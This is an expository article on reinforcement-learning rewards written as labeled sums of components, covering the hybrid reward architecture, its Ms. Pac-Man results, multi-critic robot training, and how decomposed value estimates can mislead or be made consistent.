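# Reward functions built as sums of labeled components in control tasks

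## What it means to write a reward as a labeled sum

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train walking robots, robot arms and game players. In many of these tasks, the score is a sum of named terms, such as a bonus for progress, a penalty for collisions and a smaller penalty for energy use. The names are for the engineers, since the learning algorithm needs only the total and usually receives only that. Some researchers keep the terms separate during training, so that the program holds an estimate for each one, and then use those estimates to explain or correct its behavior. How far anyone can trust such an explanation depends on what a name like "collision" still means after training.

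### Agents, returns and action values

The *agent* is the program that learns. At every time step, it receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

A reward covers one step only, and a good move often pays off much later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

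$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. It is easiest to think of as a half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one. OpenAI (2018) reported raising $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. This change lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes.

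The last piece is the *action value*, or Q:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big]$$

This is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The superscript marks the policy because the same action in the same state can have a different value under a different policy, which may choose different actions afterward.

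### A sum with names on its terms

A labeled sum has the form

$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_mR_m(s,a).$$

Here $R$ is the *total reward*, the single number per step that the agent learns to maximize. Each term is a *reward component* with a fixed weight $w_i$ and a *label*, its human-readable name. Some software defines rewards in exactly this way. In the robot-learning library documented in mjlab's *Rewards*, an engineer registers each term with a name and a weight, and a "reward manager" adds up the weighted terms. A negative weight makes a term a penalty.

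Adding sounds restrictive, but each component can be as complicated a function of the state as its designer likes, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out. They also prove the property on which most of this subject rests. Define $Q_i^\pi$ like $Q^\pi$, but with $R_i$ in place of $R$. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$
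$$= \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a),$$

where both expectations start from $s_0=s$ and $a_0=a$. The top line substitutes the definition of $R$, and the bottom line uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So the component values add up to the total value. Nothing in the argument requires the components to be independent of each other, or the labels to be accurate. It does require every term to use the same policy. If each component had its own ideal policy, the sum would add up futures that no single agent could live through together.

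### A robot carrying a cup

A robot that carries a cup of water to a table might have a reward with three components: "delivery" is +10 on arrival, "spill" is −4 at each step where water is lost, and "energy" is −0.1 at every step. These amounts already include the weights. When the outcome depends on chance, a component is an average, so if a certain jerk of the arm spills water one time in four, the spill component for that state and action is −1.

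Suppose the robot hurries, spills some water at the third step and arrives at the fifth. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Step | Discount | Delivery | Spill | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −4 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 | 9.9 |
| **Return** | | **6.56** | **−3.24** | **−0.41** | **2.91** |

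The discounted sum of the total rewards is 2.91, which is also the sum of the three component returns. If the robot instead moves carefully, it takes eight steps and spills nothing. The delivery return falls to 4.78 because delivery comes later, the spill return is 0, and the energy return is −0.57, for a total return of 4.21. If the environment is deterministic, 2.91 and 4.21 are also the action values of starting fast and starting carefully under a policy that keeps its initial pace, so starting carefully is better by 1.30.

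### Where the components come from

In the cup example the components simply appeared. In practice they have four sources, and the source affects how much a label is worth.

Sometimes the simulator's code already separates the reward into labeled components. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks. Its documentation gives the reward of a four-legged walker as a bonus for staying healthy plus a reward for moving forward, minus a control cost and a contact cost. Since the release described in Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the physics-based tasks report all their reward components separately, alongside the total reward. A variant of the humanoid task, described in Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid*, returns forward speed and control cost as two separate numbers, which weights of 1.25 and 0.1 combine into the standard single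 reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues used benchmark rewards that were already sums of components, so they only had to expose the parts. Someone still has to decide how finely to split the reward. In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split a "shaping" reward (a running bonus for getting closer to a good landing) into angle, leg contact, distance and speed. For the same task, MacGlashan and colleagues have a separate component for each leg.

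More often, a designer writes the terms specifically for the task. *SLAC* (2025), a paper on a method for training real robots, treats such composite rewards as the natural form of hard robotics tasks. The best-documented large example is the reward for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 named terms. Winning is worth 5, a hero's own death −1, each unit of gold gained 0.006, and each second in the wrong part of the map −0.15. The team wrote the list once, from its knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

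Writing a reward as a sum puts little constraint on the form of each term. The health term in that list, for example, follows a fourth-degree curve, so losing the first half of a hero's health removes about 0.28 of the term's full value and losing the second half removes about 0.72. The designers then subtracted the enemy team's average reward, mixed in the teammates' average, and multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. These operations are all linear, so one could apply them to each term separately and still have a labeled sum.

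A language model can also rewrite a reward as a labeled sum. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system for explaining trained controllers, gives a model the Python code of an existing reward function and prompts it to write a version that returns the components separately, with a list of concise names. An engineer can run both versions to see whether the components add up to the original total, but has no similarly quick way to check the names. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses a language model to produce auxiliary rewards and rules for weighting the components.

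A third possibility is to start with no components and have a network learn some that add up to the observed total. The algorithm then needs a criterion for a good split. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one from earlier work by Grimm and Singh: the agent should be able to obtain each component, and a policy that pursues one should collect little of the others. Components learned this way have no names, so any label is a person's later guess about what a network output responds to.

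Finally, people can supply a separate training signal for each component. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which of two robot videos was better on axes such as speed, safety or carefulness, including axes the annotators named themselves. A single reward model then scores a video on any axis described in words. Here the label exists before the component and is used to train it. The robot's policy receives the scores on all the axes as separate values instead of maximizing their sum, partly because Torne and colleagues expect a single total to be easier to exploit.

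### Three ways to read a label

On the simplest reading, the label "spill" means that the component is −4 when water leaves the cup and 0 otherwise. An engineer can check this by reading the component's code, but a *reward head* (a network output that predicts one component's immediate reward) has no such code.

Even a label that is accurate in this sense can mislead. In Dota 2, the reward for killing a hero is spread over three components, "Killed Hero", gold and experience. "Killed Hero" has a weight of −0.6 because the total reward for a kill would otherwise be too large. A person who looked only at that component would conclude that the designers wanted fewer kills. The total is still positive, according to a footnote in dfarhi's *Dota Reward Function*, an earlier version of the list. Gold has a weight of 0.006 per unit, so 100 gold is enough to cancel the penalty.

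A label can also describe a prediction of future reward. A *value head* is a network output that predicts one component's discounted future sum under some policy. In the hurried run, the true spill value at the start is −3.24, although the cup is still full. That value depends on how the robot will move later as well as on the water, so it changes if the policy changes, even if the reward code stays the same. A value head's prediction can also be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a Lunar Lander agent whose value estimates for "crash" drifted above zero, although a crash can only subtract from the reward.

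A component's *influence* is how much the chosen action would differ without it. In the example of the two routes to the table, the careful route still scores higher without delivery (−0.57 to −3.65) or without energy (4.78 to 3.32). Without spill, the hurried route scores higher, 6.15 to 4.21. Only spill changes the choice, even though its value is exactly zero on the route the robot takes. Delivery has the largest value on both routes, so someone judging importance by size would have picked it instead.

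### Why keep the parts separate

Juozapaitis and colleagues decompose rewards to explain an agent's choices. When a racing agent swerves, its action values show that swerving was better, but not whether the gain came from getting closer to the goal or from avoiding an obstacle. Separate values for the two could show which it was. Juozapaitis and colleagues use Dota 2, with its "sum of over 10 reward types", as an example of how ordinary training discards meaningful terms defined by the designers and gives the agent only their total. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, places reward decomposition among the methods for explaining why an agent chose a particular action.

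Labeled components have helped with debugging in practice. MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's predicted value with what the Lunar Lander agent went on to receive. Most predictions matched near the end of a run, but the one for "landing" did not. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations stayed constant during the wait, so it could not tell how soon the reward would come. Adding an input that measured the time since the craft came to rest markedly improved the prediction. In another case, a version of OpenAI Five that beat amateur teams had a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25. Its playing strength alone had not revealed the bug, but a separate record of each reward term might have.

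Seeing the value of each component can also help people who must decide whether to deploy a system. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that it helps developers catch bad behavior early, but they warn that the values are the agent's estimates and can lead people to wrong conclusions.

The other motive is faster learning. Adding reward terms can speed up learning even when the terms aren't kept separate, and this effect is easy to confuse with the effect of separating them. When OpenAI trained a one-against-one Dota agent on wins and losses alone, training was about ten times slower and stopped at a skill rating of 70, against 90 for its best agent. In the full game, Berner and colleagues found that an agent trained without the extra terms could still beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more experience. OpenAI Five did not keep the terms separate; it added them together and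 learned one value function.

Some methods go further and estimate the value of each component separately. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed giving each component its own learner, with an arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum of values. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to speed up learning with deep networks. In one test, an agent gathers fruit on a grid with ten possible fruit locations. The total value depends on all ten locations, while the value of one fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is there, so it is much easier to learn. They note that a reward has infinitely many decompositions and recommend one in which each part depends mainly on a few state variables. This criterion concerns how easy the parts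 are to learn and does not depend on what people name them.

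## One value estimate per component: the hybrid reward architecture

The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) of van Seijen and colleagues takes a reward already split into components and gives each component its own value head. They designed it to speed up learning, not to explain the agent's choices. Several robot-learning methods have since built on the design.

### One network, many heads

HRA modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns a single action value from the total reward. After each step, DQN compares its estimate $Q(s,a)$ with a better-informed target: the reward that just arrived, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Training then shrinks the squared difference. HRA does this for every component at once, minimizing

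$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(y_i-Q_i(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big], \qquad y_i=R_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a';\theta^-).$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, $\theta^-$ for an earlier copy of them, and $s'$ for the next state. The heads can share the lower layers of the network, and they all learn from the same experience. An *aggregator* adds up the heads' values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Because of the maximum in $y_i$, each head estimates values for an agent that pursues only its own component, so acting on the sum may not give the best policy. Van Seijen and colleagues accepted this limitation because the separate values are easier to learn.

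HRA squares each component's error before adding the errors together. Suppose a network overestimates the value of one fruit by 0.3 and underestimates another by 0.3. The two errors cancel in DQN's loss, so training corrects neither. HRA's loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and training corrects both. To compute this loss, HRA needs to receive each component's reward separately.

### Collecting fruit

The fruit-gathering task mentioned earlier shows how much easier it can be to estimate the component values than their total. The agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid, and each episode starts with a fruit in five of ten possible places. Each fruit is worth 1, and the episode ends when all five are gone or after 300 steps. An estimate of the total value has to cover 63,800 combinations of square and remaining fruits, while an estimate for one fruit has to cover only 200.

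Both methods used the same network, with 110 inputs (100 for the squares and 10 for the fruits), a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads that each had one output per move, and a fixed final layer that added the heads. DQN applied its loss to the sum, while HRA applied a loss to each head before the addition. HRA learned clearly better, and it did best when its heads learned the values of an agent moving at random.

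Van Seijen and colleagues added knowledge of the task in stages. First they gave each head only the agent's position and information about that head's fruit. HRA improved, while DQN got worse with the same network structure, so the structure helped only together with the separate rewards. Next they fixed a head's value at zero once its fruit was gone. This improved performance a lot, partly because the remaining problem was small enough to drop the hidden layer and store one entry per square. Finally, they replaced the fruit heads with *general value functions* (GVFs), which here estimate how useful each move is for reaching a given place. A GVF can keep learning about a place even when there is no fruit there.

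### Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game from the 1980s, the player eats pellets for 10 points each and loses a life when they touch one of four ghosts. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for 200 to 1,600 points.

HRA learned this game from object positions that Van Seijen and colleagues had extracted, not from the raw screen. They wrote the positions into 11 separate grids: one for Ms. Pac-Man, one for each ghost, one for each blue ghost, one for the fruit and one for all the pellets. They also added a penalty of −1,000 for touching a ghost, which is not part of the game's score, and gave every object its own component.

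The heads in this experiment are lookup tables. The agent learned close to 1,800 GVFs, each for one position on one of the game's four maps. Each GVF covers about a thousand states, while the object grids allow around $10^{77}$ states. An object's head looks up the GVF for the object's current position and multiplies it by a fixed amount: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost. These amounts only roughly match the game's scoring. For example, a fruit is worth anything from 100 to 5,000 points in the game, but its multiplier is always 200.

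Two further heads do not correspond to any reward, but the agent includes them in the sum it uses to choose actions. One adds random values during the first 50 steps so that the games do not all start the same way, and the other adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

The usual way to randomize Atari games is to wait a random number of steps before the agent takes over. In Ms. Pac-Man this has no effect, because the game opens with a longer pause anyway. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore report scores from this fixed start and also from random points in human games:

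| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, object grids | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C, screen pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

A3C, a deep-learning agent with a single value estimate, trained on 800 million frames, compared with about 150 million for HRA. The object grids hardly helped A3C, so the grids alone cannot explain HRA's score. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of using one value estimate per component, because HRA had its tables and exploration heads as well, and van Seijen and colleagues describe the ghost penalty only for HRA.

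A different result made the news in 2017, when Microsoft, which owned the research group, announced that its system had reached the game's maximum score of 999,990. For that run the researchers added a head that recorded the sequence of moves whenever the agent cleared a level without dying, and gave those moves a very high value the next time the level came up. This works only because the game repeats itself exactly from a fixed start. In *Where It Breaks*, a study of a language-model agent that plays Pac-Man, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that such sequences do not generalize.

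Agents that learn from a single, undivided reward have since overtaken HRA's ordinary score. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports 243,401 points for MuZero, which learns from screen images, plans with a learned model of the game, and used 40 of Google's specialized chips. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports 51,310 for MuZero and 24,079 for a newer agent, Dreamer, with 200 million steps of experience. Scores depend heavily on the setup, and MuZero averages only 3,704 in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026). Van Seijen and colleagues had argued that deep learning struggles with this game because its total value is too complex to represent compactly, but MuZero's results show that this obstacle was not fundamental.

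### The ghosts and the last pellets

Microsoft's announcement explains the aggregator with an example. If 100 pellet heads favor going right and three heads favor going left to avoid a deadly ghost, the agent goes left because the ghost multiplier is a hundred times the pellet multiplier. The first version of the system failed because of this same ghost multiplier.

With plain addition, the agent's score rose quickly to about 10,000 points and then fell. Van Seijen and colleagues looked at its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values, so the agent avoided ghosts instead of eating the last pellets. More training made this worse, presumably because the tables filled in and even distant ghosts began to produce a nonzero value.

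Suppose one pellet is left, and moving toward it raises its GVF from 0.30 to 0.34. At 10 points per pellet, the move gains 0.4 points. If the same move raises the GVF for a distant ghost from 0.020 to 0.021, it loses 1 point, so the agent turns away. With fifty pellets in the same direction, the move would gain about 20 points, and the agent would go toward them despite the ghost.

The head for the last pellet also underestimates that pellet's value. Eating it starts a new level full of pellets, but objects not yet on the screen have a value of zero, so no component includes this benefit. The ghost heads overestimate the danger from ghosts because their values are calculated for an agent that moves at random, which would run into ghosts more often than one that avoids them.

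The fix was to normalize the score. The aggregator adds up all the heads that produce points, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and then adds the ghost values with a multiplier of −10 instead of −1,000. In the example, dividing the two pellet values by the larger one gives 1 and 0.88. The move toward the pellet now gains 0.12 from the pellet values and loses 0.01 from the ghost values, so the agent makes it. With this change the score kept rising, though at first it rose more slowly per episode than the timid agent's score, because the timid agent's longer games had given that agent more experience.

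After the repair, however, the aggregator no longer computes a sum with fixed weights. It rescales the available points to the same range whether 150 pellets remain or one, so a pellet's weight relative to a ghost depends on what else is on the screen. A person who adds up the raw pellet and ghost values will sometimes predict the wrong move.

### From action values to advantages

HRA chooses an action by comparing the values of a small number of options. A robot's joint positions are continuous, so it cannot list every option. Robot learning usually trains two networks instead, an *actor* that outputs the action and a *critic* that estimates values. Training uses the critic's estimates to compute each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the average the critic estimates for that state. Policy-gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more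 likely.

With one critic head per component there is one advantage $A_i$ per component, and the update to the policy is proportional to

$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s)=\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a|s),$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(a|s)$ is the change to the network's weights that makes action $a$ more likely. The right-hand side is the ordinary update with the total advantage. So splitting the critic changes nothing unless the separate estimates are more accurate or someone gives them new weights.

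Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-legged robot using a critic with six heads, for gait, forward steps, motor torque, pelvis height, orientation and falling. Every 20 episodes, a rule updates the components' weights, giving more weight to components with a high average reward (which are presumably easy) and to components that vary a lot (which are unstable). Every component is first rescaled to between 0 and 1, which keeps the rule from giving one component more than twice the weight of another. The rescaling may matter more than the rule, since the original reward subtracts 50 for a fall.

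In simulation, the robot's reward began to rise after about 6,000 episodes with a single value estimate, 4,000 with six equally weighted heads and 2,000 with changing weights. With changing weights, the robot learned to balance first and to walk later. On slopes, the separate heads alone made almost no difference, while the changing weights added nearly 20 percentage points to the success rate at 12 degrees. On Walker2d, a standard simulated walker, most of the gain came from the separate heads. They raised the average score from 2,399 to 3,162, and adding changing weights raised it to 3,218, though the scores varied across the ten runs by more than these gains. A policy trained in simulation also worked on the physical robot, which recovered from a push.

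Separate critics have since become a common tool for legged robots, usually with one critic for a group of related rewards. *LoGo* (2026), a method for training a legged robot to look where it needs to go, has four groups: task, safety, regulation and style. It combines their advantages as

$$A=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{norm}(A_k),$$

where "norm" puts each group's advantages on a common scale, typically by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) does the same for a skateboarding robot, with groups for pushing, gliding and the transfer from simulation to reality. This prevents the ghost problem, since a penalty of −1,000 no longer counts for more just because the number is large. But it has a similar cost: the effective weight of each group now depends on how much its advantages vary in the current batch of data. If the robot hardly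 ever collides, the division can magnify small errors in the safety critic.

Some systems skip this step. *PUMA* (2026), which trains four-legged robots for parkour, normalizes only the combined advantage, so a group with large values can still dominate unless the designers choose weights that prevent it.

### A language model that schedules the weights

Huang and colleagues use a fixed rule, which may suit one robot but not another. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (AHRS) uses GPT-4o to choose the rule during training. Before training, GPT-4o writes a set of weighting rules. For example, one gives more weight to components with high returns, and another to components that have recently improved. Every 100 training epochs, GPT-4o receives the current and past values of each component's average return and variance, and picks a rule for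 the next 100 epochs.

The prompt also explains what each component means, so here the labels can affect what the robot learns. The labeled components sometimes overlap. In the drone task, one component rewards being near the target, and another combines nearness with being upright, so a change in position affects both.

The researchers tested AHRS on six simulated robots, against proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that learns from the total, and against a PPO version of Huang and colleagues' method:

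| Task | PPO | Fixed rule | AHRS without added reward | AHRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnymalTerrain (four-legged robot) | 22.26 | 23.25 | 23.47 | 23.64 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 9,503 | 8,852 | 9,562 | 10,118 |
| ShadowHand (robot hand) | 7,000 | 7,350 | 7,448 | 7,642 |
| Quadcopter (drone) | 1,268 | 1,291 | 1,297 | 1,344 |
| AllegroHand (robot hand) | 4,502 | 4,409 | 4,582 | 4,647 |
| Cassie (two-legged robot) | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.67 |

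AHRS beats PPO by 6.48% on average, or by about 4.3% without an extra reward component that the language model also writes. The fixed rule gains only about 1% and falls below PPO on two tasks, so using separate critics with changing weights does not always improve performance.

The choice of rule seems to matter. When the researchers picked rules at random, or had the model write the weights directly, the average result was slightly worse than plain PPO. On two harder tasks, in which a pair of hands opens scissors or a bottle, AHRS gained about 9.5%. All these results come from simulation, and some differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

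### Splits for learning and splits for meaning

An HRA component such as "the pellet in this corner" is both easy to learn and easy to understand, but a component can have one of these properties without the other. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) follows HRA's reasoning and splits the value of a sequence of goals into one value per goal, so that a small network can handle a sequence of any length. Other designs group rewards by how often they arrive. *GUIDE* (2026), a navigation method for legged robots, has one critic for rare task rewards and another for frequent progress rewards. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) gives the reward for footstep timing its own critic because it arrives less often than the others.

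Another common split is by sign. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of brain-inspired methods that send positive and negative rewards to separate channels. One of them, MaxPain, updates the negative channel with a minimum instead of the usual maximum, so information about punishments spreads more sharply.

Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, give a general recipe for splitting a reward into channels. Each channel can store its values on its own scale, such as a logarithmic one that magnifies small differences. To choose an action, the agent converts all the values back to the ordinary scale and adds them with fixed weights. Logarithms are undefined for negative numbers, which is one reason to separate rewards by sign.

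Averaging varied returns on a logarithmic scale underestimates their mean. If returns of 1 and 100 are equally likely, their mean is 50.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 10. The algorithm therefore averages over chance on the ordinary scale first, then transforms the result and moves the stored value toward it. Fatemi and Tavakoli prove that the total converges to the optimal action values if the slope of each transformation stays within bounds and the learning rates shrink suitably. On 55 Atari games, they tested a version with one channel for positive rewards and one for negative rewards, using a scale that is logarithmic for small values and linear for large ones. It mostly beat the worse of the purely linear and purely logarithmic versions and was competitive with the better one.

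Fatemi and Tavakoli also suggest splitting rewards by size. For rewards between 0 and 100, three channels could handle small, medium and large ones, each rescaled to at most 1 and then weighted by 1, 10 and 100. They warn that a small error in the top channel can then outweigh the lower ones, much as the ghosts did. They also say that a single channel's value has no specific meaning except as part of the total. That is too strong if the policy stops changing, since each value can then be the channel's expected return under that policy. But an expected return from "large rewards" still explains little, because in Ms. Pac-Man that channel would mix bananas with blue ghosts.

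*TalkToAgent* splits for meaning instead, and its prompt does not ask for components that are easy to learn.

Merging reward components can hide the reason the robot with the cup should slow down, which is that it might spill the water. A split by sign would merge spill and energy into one negative channel, worth −3.65 on the hurried route, and leave delivery at 6.56. A split by frequency would merge delivery and spill, which both arrive rarely, into a channel worth 3.32, and leave energy at −0.41. Either split adds up to the correct 2.91 and might be a sensible choice for training, but neither gives spill its own value.

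## When component values describe what the agent will do

If a robot carries water to a table, a separate value for spillage helps an engineer understand the robot's behavior only if it predicts how much water the robot will spill. The heads in Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) don't predict this, because each one estimates the value of pursuing its own component alone. The robot can't both stand still to save energy and hurry to the table, so the sum of these estimates can be badly wrong even when each one is exact.

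### Waiting for two prizes

Suppose an agent has three actions in a single state. "Treasure" gives a reward of 15 and ends the episode, "gold" gives 10 and ends it, and "wait" gives nothing and leaves the agent in the same state. The reward has one component for treasure and one for gold, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best choice is to take the treasure immediately.

An agent rewarded only for treasure could wait one step and then take it, so the treasure head assigns waiting a value of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. For the same reason, the gold head assigns waiting a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The aggregator adds these and gets 22.5 for waiting, against 15 for treasure and 10 for gold, so the agent waits. One step later it faces the same state and the same values, so it waits forever and receives nothing.

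More training would not help, because the heads have already learned their targets perfectly. The trouble is in the sum. Write $Q_i^*$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve on component $i$ alone, with the weight included. No policy can collect more of a component than the policy devoted to it, so for every policy $\pi$

$$\sum_i Q_i^\pi(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_i Q_i^*(s,a).$$

Each component's optimal value is at least as high as its value under any policy, including the policy that is best for the total reward. The sum of the optimal component values is therefore never below the optimal total value, and the two are equal only when one policy is best for every component. When the agent has to give up one of the prizes, waiting looks good under this sum because it delays that loss.

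Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues call such a state an *attractor* in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The state in this example becomes an attractor when the discount factor exceeds 15/(15 + 10) = 0.6. Below that, the delay reduces the estimated value by more than the second prize seems to add. Above 0.6, breaking ties at random would not free the agent, since waiting scores strictly higher than any other action.

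An attractor can occur even when the agent has no action for waiting. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent next to a wall, with a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Stepping toward one fruit moves the agent away from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, that step scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.36, while bumping into the wall scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. They prove that attractors cannot occur if no action is worse for any component than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, but navigation usually does not.

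### Which next action to use

The learning rules in this area share one form. After each step, head $i$ moves its estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ toward

$$r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $r_i$ is the component's reward and $s'$ is the next state. They differ in the next action $a'$:

- HRA uses the head's own best action, $\arg\max_a Q_i(s',a)$, which can differ from head to head.
- Decomposed SARSA uses the action that the agent actually took next.
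- Decomposed Q-learning uses the best action for the sum, $\arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s',a)$.

Russell and Zimdars identified the problem with HRA's rule in 2003, long before HRA. They showed that an agent built to their design, called Q-decomposition, behaves suboptimally if each component's learner runs ordinary Q-learning on its own reward. Each learner then computes its values as if it would choose all the later actions. They called this mistake the *illusion of control*, according to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their remedy was a standard rule called SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action). With SARSA, every learner learns about the same sequence of actions, and the agent as a whole reaches an optimal policy.

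A drawback of using SARSA for explanation is that its values include the results of random actions the agent takes to explore during training. Engineers usually switch exploration off afterward. If the agent in the example picks a random action one time in ten, its gold head assigns waiting a value of about 0.3, although the finished agent will never take the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation compares the chosen action with the rejected ones, and the agent can learn about those only by trying them.

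Decomposed Q-learning removes the effect of exploration from the values. In the example, taking the treasure is the next action with the highest summed value, so the treasure head's value for waiting is 13.5 and the gold head's is 0. Their sum, 13.5, is less than the 15 for taking the treasure immediately, so the agent takes it. The gold head's value of 0 also shows that this agent will not collect any gold later.

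The rule works for the total because the heads' targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target:

$$\sum_i\Big[r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a^+)\Big]=r+\gamma\max_a\sum_i Q_i(s',a),$$

where $a^+$ is the best next action for the sum and $r$ is the total reward. Laroche and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to show that the total converges to the optimal value, provided every head sees the full state. But a correct total could still hide wrong parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues, who took their version of the rule from earlier work on teams of cooperating agents, proved that the parts converge too: each component's estimate converges to that component's true value under the optimal policy.

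The convergence theorem covers values stored in a table. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink, but not too fast (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The usual proof relies on every update bringing the estimates closer to a fixed answer. Early in training, updates to the component estimates lack this property because the best action for the sum keeps changing. After a finite number of updates the property holds, and the component estimates then converge to the correct values.

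The theorem refers to "the" optimal policy, but when actions tie there can be several, and the component values can depend on which one the agent follows. If the gold were also worth 15, waiting would still be worth 13.5 in total. The treasure head would account for all of that value if the agent broke the tie in favor of treasure, and the gold head would if it chose gold.

### The values of a random agent

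Another way to make the heads agree is to have all of them evaluate an agent that acts at random. The target then uses the average over all next actions in place of a single $a'$. In the example, the value $W$ of waiting satisfies

$$W=0.9\times\frac{15+10+W}{3},$$

which gives about 10.7. The agent takes the treasure.

The target is consistent across heads because every head evaluates the same fixed random policy, so their values add up to that policy's value for the total reward. Van Seijen and colleagues call the target "semi-consistent" when choosing the action with the highest sum gives a good policy that may not be optimal. They were surprised by how often this happened in navigation tasks.

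The four rules give these values for waiting:

| Next action in the target | Treasure head | Gold head | Sum | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's own best | 13.5 | 9.0 | 22.5 | Wait |
| Action taken (10% random) | 13.0 | 0.3 | 13.3 | Treasure |
| Best for the sum | 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 | Treasure |
| Average over all actions | 6.4 | 4.3 | 10.7 | Treasure |

The values in the bottom row add up correctly, but they describe an agent that moves at random, which nobody intends to run. Anyone who read the gold value of 4.3 as a forecast would be misled. Using the random-policy target can also lead to bad choices near danger. Suppose the agent must step onto a ledge to reach the treasure. From the ledge, one move reaches the treasure and two others make the agent fall, for −10 each. The random-policy target values the step onto the ledge at 0.9 × (15 − 10 − 10)/3 = −1.5, although the step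 is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 to an agent that chooses its next move well.

### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the first three rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough that they could compute the true component values exactly. The agent loses 10 for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar. Two treasures are worth 1 and 15, and a monster carries a penalty. Cliffs, monsters and treasures end the episode, but gold does not. The best route goes around a range of cliffs and past the monster to the larger treasure.

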